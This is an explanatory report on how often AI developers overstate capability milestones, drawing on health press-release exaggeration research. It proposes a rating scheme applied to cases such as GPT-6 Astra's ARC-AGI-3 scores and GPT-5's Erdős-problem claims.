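# Inflated AI milestone announcements: how often they occur, who makes them, and what they do to forecasts and policy

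## What makes an AI milestone claim inflated?

A milestone claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done something for the first time, such as beating a champion at a board game or proving an open conjecture, or that it has reached a named level, most often human performance. Companies, universities and governments that build AI regularly make such claims. Few people can test these systems themselves. Most investors, reporters and legislators learn what AI can do from its developers' announcements, some of which go further than the developers' own results.

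### From a test result to a decision

A milestone claim usually passes through four stages, and details can be lost between each stage and the next. The first is source evidence, the most direct record of what the system did, such as a paper, a proof, a test log or the released model. The developer then writes an announcement, which may be a press release, a blog post, a launch video or an executive's post. Journalists turn the announcement into news reports. Finally, someone relies on the news to make a forecast or a decision, such as which software to buy or which law to draft.

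When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had already tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that governs what it can remember and which tools it can use. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for carrying reasoning forward and compressing long sessions.

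OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening lines of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. A table further down compared it with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a footnote disclosed the harness. The two figures were not comparable, because Sol's came from the standard harness. The technology site The Next Web published both without a caveat and later acknowledged this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over Sol's 7.8%.

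Plain slips enter along the same route. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported a perfect score on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI gives 42.4% for ExploitGym; the perfect score was on a different test, ExploitBench. At the far end of the chain, readers use such numbers to judge which company is ahead and which model to adopt, as the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2024) observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*

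### The gap on the day

A milestone claim is inflated when its wording goes beyond what its source evidence supported on the day the developer made it. In an invented example, a company gives its new model 100 multiple-choice questions from old medical licensing exams, and the model gets 90 right. No doctors answer the same questions for comparison. Here are five ways to word the result, from weakest to strongest.

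| Wording | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|
| "The model answered 90 of 100 past exam questions correctly." | The test log |
| "The model scores 90% on the medical licensing exam." | Questions that represent the whole exam and that the model had not met in training |
| "The model beats doctors on the licensing exam." | Doctors' scores on the same questions under the same conditions |
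| "The model knows as much medicine as a doctor." | Broader tests, and reason to think that exam marks track knowledge in models as they do in people |
| "AI can now do a doctor's job." | Trials with real patients across the range of a doctor's work |

The test log fully supports only the wording at the top. Even "scores 90%" goes slightly beyond it, because if the 100 questions are a random sample of the exam, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval). Nothing in the log supports the comparison with doctors, although it may well be true. Raters can grade how far the wording goes beyond the evidence on a scale from 0 to 3.

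In real announcements, the numbers are seldom the problem. Chan judges that specific claims about test scores are "almost always correct" while headline claims often mislead. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, makes both kinds of claim within a few lines. It opens with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" and goes on to cite record results on tests of computer work, which OpenAI gives as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those may be the best scores anyone had achieved, but they are far too low to support the opening claim.

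Inflation is different from falsehood. A claim is false if the thing did not happen, whatever the developer knew. The company in the example would have made an inflated claim about doctors even if a fair contest later proved it right. A claim can also be false without being inflated, as when a developer accurately reports a careful test that had a flaw nobody had found yet.

Claims that later come true should also be judged by the evidence available when they were made. In 2017, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that the vision of self-driving cars was achievable "right now", one of several such statements that Thais (2024) collected in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities. Huang's claim therefore holds up better to outside checking today, but this adds nothing to the evidence available in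 2017.

Predictions are another separate category. "AI will do a doctor's job by 2030" describes a future event, so the time to check it is 2030. Predictions are sometimes hard to distinguish from reports. In another example from Thais, Elon Musk called self-driving "almost...a solved problem" in 2015, and the word "almost" made a forecast read like a report.

### Benchmarks, baselines and proofs

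Much of the evidence for milestone claims comes from benchmarks. A benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. Designers have to keep benchmarks cheap to run and easy to repeat, so many consist of multiple-choice questions, even though people mostly use the models for open-ended work. Chan advises against treating differences of less than one percentage point as meaningful, especially on benchmarks where all the models already do well.

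A claim of "human level" also needs a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test, and its meaning depends on who those people were. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation recruited about 500 members of the general public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who finished. ARC Prize found that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features switched on, needed fewer actions than that median on 96.0% of levels. This is a real human comparison, but a more specific one than "human parity" suggests, because it covers only members of the public who finished each level. The result might be different against expert puzzlers.

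In an independent evaluation, someone outside the developer's control runs the test. Such testers have less reason to highlight only the flattering results. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The Next Web reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general intelligence index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI's own launch table has nearly the same figures, 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. Astra led on many other tests, so the claim that it was "most intelligent" depended on which rankings OpenAI chose, as readers could see on the launch page.

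Mathematics allows a stricter check. A computer-checked proof is written in a formal language, such as Lean, and a program has verified every step. Readers don't have to trust the developer or rely on a referee to read hundreds of pages carefully. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the announcement, and the program can't settle disputes about credit or conduct. For example, when OpenAI announced a solution to a grand challenge concerning the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, raised "troubling questions" about how the company had done it.

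### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The inflation in some announcements can't be measured because their key terms have no agreed definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that can match people at all kinds of tasks.

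Brockman's other remarks that day varied in strength. The firmest was "I think we're there", reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), though in the same remark he left readers to decide for themselves. Forlini quotes him as saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, but that Brockman, its president, personally thought it was.

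A scorer would first have to pick a definition, and at least three were in circulation on launch day:

- OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", the version that Franzen (2026) cites in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. To test it, someone would have to compare Astra with human workers across a large share of the economy. OpenAI has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials did not include it.
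- The Next Web gives OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans". No agreed test corresponds to that.
- For ARC Prize, AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's own benchmark bears on this directly, and Astra all but cleared it. The foundation still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world does not. It had also warned, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a full score would not amount to proof.

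Under the charter's definition, the claim went beyond the evidence that OpenAI published that day. Under the others, the claim either can't be judged or was not shown to be true. Without a definition, "AGI era" can't be called inflated or sound, and the word "era" adds to the problem because an era, unlike a model, can't be tested. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. The statement spread despite its vagueness. The Next Web's headline had Brockman saying that AGI "has arrived", and *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), in Information Age, was an equally blunt reply from within the Australian computing profession.

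### Inflated claims and "AI hype"

Researchers who write about exaggeration in AI more often use the word "hype", which Thais defines broadly as any performance claim, capability narrative or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support requires properly designed and reproducible research, results that hold outside the original experiment, and exact language. A developer whose model did well on a multiple-choice benchmark should report that result, not claim that the model understands language.

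This definition covers many claims that a comparison of announcement and evidence leaves out. Under it, "Welcome to the AGI era" counts as hype even if no one has settled what AGI means. So do unsupported remarks by journalists and by academics with nothing to sell. The two standards differ most when the evidence is bad. BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of whether it could follow arguments, but Niven and Kao showed in 2019 that it had been exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. A press release that accurately repeated the original score would not have been inflated, since it matched the evidence as people then understood it. Under Thais's definition it would have been hype even before 2019, because the result did not generalise.

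The broad definition also has drawbacks. It counts a score on a company's unpublished internal benchmark as hype even when the company reports the score exactly, because outsiders cannot reproduce it. OpenAI lists several such benchmarks for Astra. The definition also ignores how much a claim exaggerates, so it treats "scores 90% on the exam" and "can do a doctor's job" alike. And it ignores when a claim was made, which makes it hard to separate developers who overreached from developers whom later research corrected. The narrower definition works better for tracking what developers did with the evidence they had, while the broader one works better for judging whether a technology works. Both definitions count only overstatement as hype.

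### Errors in the other direction

An understated capability is a description of AI that falls short of what the best available systems could do at the time. These errors are easy to make because the facts change quickly. Willison notes that ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. Two leading models of that period, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who then wrote that AI could not cope with unfamiliar games had good evidence, but by early September the claim was badly wrong. ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, had also wrongly expected that people would continue to need fewer moves than machines.

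Test conditions can hide an ability as well as exaggerate one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game on which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress long sessions. OpenAI obviously preferred the higher score, but the foundation has since run Astra with the same kind of features, confirmed how much they matter, and decided to publish both scores from now on. Reporting only Astra's 62.7% would understate what the system can do, while reporting only the 99.9% would hide the test conditions.

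A reader who dismissed every announcement would also have missed results that don't depend on test settings. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra then helped prove a bound of 186, and OpenAI published the proof with the launch.

Overstatement causes a more familiar kind of harm. Thais cites an outside audit that found a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed most cases, despite its maker's performance claims. But developers can have an interest in understating dangerous abilities, because a low score is reassuring. Chan makes this case about an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 could help people develop biological weapons. The study split the task into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and GPT-4 improved experts' performance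 at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task and that the combined improvement was significant.

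## How do health researchers measure exaggeration in press releases?

Chan found the problem in OpenAI's biological weapons study by reading one document closely. Measuring how often announcements are exaggerated requires reading hundreds of them and applying the same written rules to each. Health researchers have done this for more than a decade, and the best-known method comes from a team at Cardiff University. In its first study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), the team examined whether journalists add the exaggerations in health news or pick them up from press releases.

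### Comparing three texts

The researchers gathered the 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about published studies with possible relevance to human health. They matched each release to the journal paper behind it and to any print or online stories in the national press, and found 668 stories. Coding one paper with its release and stories took three to four hours.

Coders compared each press release with the paper it described. They counted a release as exaggerated if its wording was stronger than the paper's, whether or not the paper was right. This meant they didn't have to judge the science, which would have required experts in every field the releases covered.

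They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

- **Advice.** The scale has four levels: no advice, implicit advice (such as a remark that exercising with a friend helps children keep fit), explicit advice to someone other than the general public, such as doctors, and explicit advice to the reader. The strongest piece of advice anywhere in the text set the score.
- **Causal claims from correlational research.** In such research, scientists observe people without assigning them to treatments. If wine drinkers get a disease more often, wine may raise the risk, the disease may lead people to drink, or some third factor may go along with both.
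- **Inference to humans.** For studies of animals, cells or simulations, coders recorded whether the text presented the finding as explicitly non-human, implicitly human or explicitly human.

The scale for causal claims has seven levels, shown here from weakest to strongest with wine and cancer as the example.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| No statement | (nothing to compare) |
| No relation | Drinking wine is unrelated to cancer |
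| Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| Ambiguous | Drinking wine linked to cancer risk |
| Conditional causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
| Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk |
| Unconditionally causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

The coders took the claim from the headline and first two sentences of releases and news stories, where writers usually put the main point. For papers, they used the abstract and discussion. They counted any move up the scale as exaggeration, even from "associated with" to "linked to".

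A second coder independently repeated the work on 27% of the releases and papers and 21% of the news stories. The coders agreed 91% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement after removing what luck would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* gives the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each label a random 10% of releases as exaggerated. They will agree on about 82% of releases by chance, mostly because both say "not exaggerated" so often (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agreed on 91%, they would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and kappa would be 0.5. The Cardiff coders' kappa was almost 0.9. A high kappa shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but the rules may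 still be poor.

Exaggeration was common. Each rate covers only the releases in which that kind of exaggeration could occur. Of the 213 releases where the paper, release or news contained advice, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did. Of 182 releases on correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper. Of 105 releases on research in animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the paper in applying the results to humans.

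### From percentages to an odds ratio

News stories tended to exaggerate when the press releases did. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The figures were 58% and 17% for exaggerated advice, and 86% and 10% for exaggerated inference to humans.

The study reports an odds ratio of 20 for causal claims. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among stories about overstated releases, 81 in every 100 exaggerated and 19 did not, so the odds were 81/19, or about 4.3. Among the other stories, the odds were 18/82, or about 0.22. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 19.4. The published figure is 19.7 before rounding, and the two differ because the percentages used here are rounded.

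Both the percentages and the ratio come from a statistical model (generalised estimating equations) that allows for several stories about the same release. The causal analysis covered 261 stories but only 95 releases. If reporters at five newspapers all work from one overstated release, their stories are not five independent pieces of evidence, and counting them that way would make the result look more certain than it is. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) explain the logic in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, a later repeat of the study. If all the stories about a release were alike, the effective sample size would be the number of releases, and if they had nothing in common, it would be the number of stories. The model estimates where the data lie between these extremes and weights the stories to match. With this correction,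 the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 7.6 to 51.

Exaggeration was 4.5 times as likely (81% divided by 18%), not 20 times, even though the odds ratio was 20. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, warn against the common mistake of reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The two are close only when the outcome is rare, and exaggerated health news is not rare.

### Repeating the count

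The team next studied press releases issued by journals. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, coded 534 releases from eight journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Journals exaggerated less than universities did, with 23% of releases overstating advice and 21% overstating causal claims. Researchers are usually less involved in journal releases than in university ones, which seems at odds with many scientists' assumption that researchers restrain their press offices.

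For the 2019 replication, Bratton and colleagues sampled 348 press releases from the same 20 universities, covering the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and had two people code all the material. The results for causal claims barely differed from those of the original study.

| Causal claims | Releases overstated | News overstated when release was | News overstated when release was not | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
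|---|---|---|---|---|
| University releases, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | 33% | 81% | 18% | 19.7 (7.6 to 51.4) |
| Journal releases, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | 21% | 80% | 26% | 10.9 (3.9 to 30.1) |
| University releases, 2014 and 2015 (Bratton and colleagues) | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 (9.0 to 62.2) |

The replication did not reproduce the advice result. In it, 49% of stories exaggerated advice when the press release had done so and 60% when it had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues blame the scale. If a study links chocolate to better health and the press officer adds a sensible warning not to eat too much, the coders have to record exaggerated advice because the paper gave none, a problem that full double coding could not fix.

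For animal research, news stories still tended to exaggerate when the press releases did, but the share of exaggerated releases fell from 36% to 21%. Universities had sometimes left animals out of releases to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. In 2014 many of them signed an agreement to mention animal research openly, which probably explains much of the fall.

Hand coding is too slow for tracking thousands of releases. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, trained a language model on about 2,000 hand-labelled sentences and ran it on releases from EurekAlert!, an international distribution site. Their test was stricter than Cardiff's, counting only cases where the paper claimed only a correlation and the release claimed a direct cause. Of 6,244 eligible releases, 22% exaggerated. The rate was again higher for universities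 (25.3%) than for journals (16.7%).

These percentages depend heavily on the scale. The Cardiff team later found that readers do not consistently see "might increase" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with". According to Yu and colleagues, when the team merged those levels, the rate of causal exaggeration in the 2011 university releases fell from 33% to 19%. Much of the exaggeration first counted was therefore a change in wording that many readers would not notice.

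In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) adapted the Cardiff categories into a word list for research on CTE, a brain disease found in people with repeated head impacts. Each word on the list has a score (for example, 2 for "increased", 1 for "risk" and 0 for "associated"), and a text's score is the average. They found stronger language in 39 of 61 releases than in the matching abstracts. But the list ignores context, so "associated with an increased risk" averages 1, the same as "suggests", although it only states a correlation. The release with the widest gap from its abstract contained only one causal word. The Cardiff studies give better evidence because their coders read whole sentences.

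### Did the first study change anything?

After the 2014 paper attracted wide attention among press officers, the team checked whether their habits had changed. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared releases from the six months after the 2014 paper's publication with releases from the same months a year earlier. They used the merged scale and removed mentions of the year so that coders could not tell the two periods apart. They also excluded papers that had already made causal claims, which left 98 releases. The rate of causal overstatement fell from 28% to 13%.

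The authors warn that their evidence is correlational. Press offices may have changed staff, and other people were also criticising health news at the time. The rate was 19% in 2011, so 2014 may have been a bad year and the next year closer to normal. Yu and colleagues found a mild decline from 2010 onwards in their international sample, with no sharp drop around 2014 or 2015. There could still have been a local effect in the UK, but chance remains a serious possibility because there were few releases and the margins of error were wide (16% to 45% for the first period).

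Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that even a real improvement in releases would show up only weakly in the news. If about 70% of stories overstate findings after an overstated release and 15% do otherwise, cutting overstated releases from 28% to 13% should lower the rate in the news only from about 30% to 22%.

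### A randomised trial

None of these studies can show that press releases cause exaggeration in the news. Some papers may be easy to overstate, so the press officer and the journalist could make the same exaggeration independently. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested for cause in a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices.

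The researchers randomly assigned each draft the offices sent in to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" or "is linked to" for observational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got a synonym change that did not affect the meaning. Press officers could refuse any suggestion. Coders who did not know which group each release was in then scored 2,257 news items.

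The main analysis was by intention to treat, which compares the groups as randomised, whether or not the press officers followed the suggestions. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news items when the researchers had tried to align the press release with the evidence, and in 52% when they had not. The main claims in the text matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of items respectively, which was not a significant difference.

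The effect was small mainly because the groups' releases ended up similar. Of the 144 releases due for alignment, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim, so the researchers could suggest changes to only 59. Press officers accepted them for 35. Control releases were often careful too, perhaps because press offices that volunteer for such a trial already care about accuracy. In the alignment groups, 76% of release headlines matched the evidence, compared with 70% in the other groups.

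An as-treated analysis ignores the randomly assigned groups and sorts the releases by their actual wording. The gap was much larger in this analysis, with 60% of news headlines matching the evidence when the release headline did, against 32% when it did not. The analysis compares releases that really differed, but it loses the benefit of randomisation because press officers chose the wording. For example, a plainly tentative study might lead both the press officer and the reporter to write "may".

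The two results are compatible. Even if the whole 28-point gap were causal, a six-point difference between the groups' releases would move news headlines by less than two points, so the trial's randomised comparison couldn't show much. The four-point gain it found came from the group that received both kinds of suggestion, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence. The figure was 49% in the group that received alignment suggestions alone and 52% in the control group. The main evidence that releases shape the news is the repeated association between the two and the fact that journalists work from press releases.

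### Does caution cost coverage?

The Cardiff studies found no sign that press officers need to exaggerate to get news coverage. Among university releases from 2011, 57% of those with overstated causal claims got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the replication, the figures were 57% and 56%. Journal releases with exaggerated advice were covered less often than those without it (34% against 53%). When Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal releases, those with a caveat about causation were covered more often than those without one (63% against 47%).

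In the trial, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims. This is weak evidence about the effect of alignment, because the wording hardly differed between the groups. The added statements about cause are a better test, because 40% of releases in the groups assigned them carried one, against 17% in the other groups. Coverage was 53% in the assigned groups and 56% in the others, again not a significant difference. Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose among releases that differed only in the strength of the claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices, which they mostly explained by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

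By contrast, *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), by Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), analysed 129 releases from Dutch universities and medical centres and found that exaggerated ones were 1.45 times as likely as the others to get coverage. The interval around that estimate, 1.02 to 2.04, only just excludes no difference. Any effect of exaggeration on coverage is probably modest, but the Cardiff samples are too small to rule one out.

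### When the paper is the problem

Comparing a press release with its paper misses any exaggeration already in the paper. In the 2020 study, about 40% of 168 papers based on correlational evidence made causal claims, and a release that repeated such a claim word for word would score as accurate. Researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that makes a study's results look stronger than its design and data allow. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin. The typical report on clinical trials found it in more than half of the papers examined, though the rates ranged from about 10% to 100%. Press releases therefore probably exaggerate the evidence more often than the Cardiff figures suggest. Some papers are too cautious, however, and a stronger release may then be justified.

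Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read that X "is associated with an increased risk of" Y tend to conclude that X causes Y. A release can therefore score perfectly on the seven-level scale and still leave readers believing that X causes Y.

The Cardiff samples come from prominent UK universities, journals and funders, and cover health research only. The Dutch and EurekAlert! studies extend the findings to other countries, but not to other subjects. In all of these studies, the researchers could look up a published paper for each release.

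## How can the press-release method be applied to AI announcements?

AI developers often announce results without a journal paper, so researchers cannot copy the Cardiff comparison directly. When a paper exists, the company that made the announcement usually wrote it. Outsiders may have no access to the model, and AI systems' abilities change within months. The method has to change to account for each of these differences.

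### What does not carry over

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to a peer-reviewed paper is usually the developer's technical report, which no journal has reviewed. Exaggeration in the source itself, which the Cardiff comparison couldn't detect, is therefore a bigger concern.

Such reports can offer little evidence for their claims. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 reports on language models with downloadable weights and found 73 claims that some part of a model's design or training was new. For 19 of them, the developers had compared versions with and without the new part while keeping the model's size and training data the same. For another 20, the versions compared also differed in other ways, and for 34 there was no comparison. Türkoğlu stresses that an untested claim may still be true, but a rater can't credit the developer with having tested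 it.

Raters should therefore work from results, such as score tables, test logs and proofs, rather than from the developer's summary of them. Outside the social sciences and humanities, even journal articles tend to state their main claim more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion. Thelwall (2026) found this in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* by having a language model rate the claim's strength in different parts of the articles. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which uses a language model to check claims in computer science papers, has a useful rule that evidence doesn't count if it only repeats the authors' own judgement.

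Raters can score less of an announcement when the model is unreleased. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came from an internal model, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that outsiders can inspect the proof more easily than they can repeat the search that produced it. They can check what the system proved, but they depend on OpenAI's account of how much people helped.

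The speed of change in AI also makes announcements harder to rate. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 especially hard and interesting unsolved problems for Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. A rater who scores a spring announcement in the autumn may find a claim reasonable because later systems have caught up with it.

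Raters can make two separate judgements, a gap score and a later verdict. The gap score measures how far the announcement went beyond the evidence that existed that day. Tests run by that day count even if the developer published them later, but tests run afterwards do not. The later verdict, which is always dated, records whether the claim held, held in a narrower form, failed, or remains unresolved after outside checking.

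The gap score and the verdict can conflict. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because they shared a sign error. An announcement that had described those manuscripts accurately would keep its gap score of 0 but receive the verdict "failed".

### Five dimensions, rated 0 to 3

The following scheme is this report's own adaptation of the Cardiff method to AI claims, and nobody has validated it. Raters score each claim twice on each dimension, once for what the evidence supports and once for what the announcement asserts.

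| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | No comparison with people | Ordinary people matched or beaten | Experts matched | Experts surpassed |
| Scope | These test items | This kind of task | A whole field | A general ability |
| Autonomy | People did the main work | People and the system shared it | People set the task and checked the result | No human help |
| Novelty | Known result retrieved | Known result worked out afresh | New but minor result | Long-open problem solved |
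| Readiness | Staged demonstration | Works in repeated tests | Limited use by real users | Routine use |

The gap score on each dimension is the announcement's rating minus the evidence's rating. An announcement counts as inflated on a dimension if the gap is 1 or more, and as understated if the gap is negative. Suppose the invented company whose model answered 90 of 100 old medical exam questions announces that the model "beats doctors on the licensing exam". The announcement scores 3 on comparison and the evidence scores 0, because no doctors took the test, so the gap is 3. The gap on scope is 1, because the company tested 100 questions but made a claim about the exam. If another developer's tests showed a model surpassing specialists, but its safety report said only that the model performed about as well as ordinary people, the comparison gap would be −2.

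Two of the dimensions have a precedent. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) proposed rating AI-assisted mathematics separately for how much the AI did and how much the result matters. They compared the idea to the standard levels of vehicle autonomy. Their scale for results runs from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough, and they placed none of their own work in the top two levels.

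The gaps shouldn't be added together, because an announcement that overstated novelty by one point and understated autonomy by one point would total 0 and look accurate. For much the same reason, *From Solvers to Research* treats its six proposed kinds of evidence for judging AI mathematics as related but not interchangeable.

Counting an announcement as inflated if any one dimension shows a gap has a different drawback, because it gives raters five chances to record a false gap. If they do so 5% of the time on each dimension, independently, the chance of at least one false gap in an accurate announcement is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A study should therefore report each dimension separately and treat any combined figure with caution.

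The raters also need some rules for awkward cases:

- **Silence.** If the announcement makes no claim on a dimension, raters leave it blank and the claim doesn't count towards that dimension's rate, as in the Cardiff studies.
- **Undefined people.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that some developers report scores "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. Such a claim scores 1 in the announcement and 0 in the evidence until the developer describes the people.
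- **No public evidence.** Scoring the evidence as 0 throughout would make almost any claim look inflated, although the company may have good private data. A study should count these announcements separately.
- **Claims that AI can't do something.** "LLMs fail at ECG interpretation" is an example from *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, which estimates that 52.5% of abstracts generalise from particular models to a whole class. A wide scope makes this kind of claim too pessimistic, so raters should reverse the sign of the scope gap.

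Validation would begin with several people scoring the same announcements independently. Researchers would also need to check that readers notice the difference between adjacent levels, which was a problem with the original Cardiff scale.

### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

An episode from October 2025 shows how to apply the scheme. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems in his papers, and Bloom collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of that month, 685 of the 1,105 problems were marked open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and not found one. Some problems marked open had therefore already been solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems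 changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine reports that some of those changes reflected solutions that were already years old.

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had been trying ChatGPT for literature searches. He gave it problem 339, which Erdős and a co-author had posed in a 100-page paper cited by about 700 later works. ChatGPT found a published solution on its first attempt. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* The two asked GPT-5 to search for solutions to every Erdős problem still marked open.

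eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) sets out in order the X posts in which OpenAI staff described the results. On 12 October, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then posted about ten problems that were "listed as open", and reported significant partial progress on eleven others. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which had "all been open for decades".

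Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He replied that "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of" (quoted in Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*.

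Here is how Weil's main claim, about the ten problems, scores.

| Dimension | Evidence | Weil's post | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | – | – | – | Weil did not compare GPT-5 with people |
| Scope | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ten specific problems in both |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | 0 | GPT-5 did the searching and people checked what it found; Weil credited GPT-5 but did not deny human help |
| Novelty | 0 | 3 | **3** | GPT-5 retrieved published solutions; Weil described problems unsolved for decades |
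| Readiness | – | – | – | Weil said nothing about use |

All the inflation is in the novelty score, and it came from a small change of wording. Sellke wrote that the problems were "listed as open", which described a label on a website, so his post scores 0 for novelty, the same as the evidence. Weil called them "previously unsolved", which is a claim about the state of mathematics. Both could say that GPT-5 had "found solutions", because the phrase can mean either looking solutions up or working them out. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for using that phrase when he knew what GPT-5 had done.

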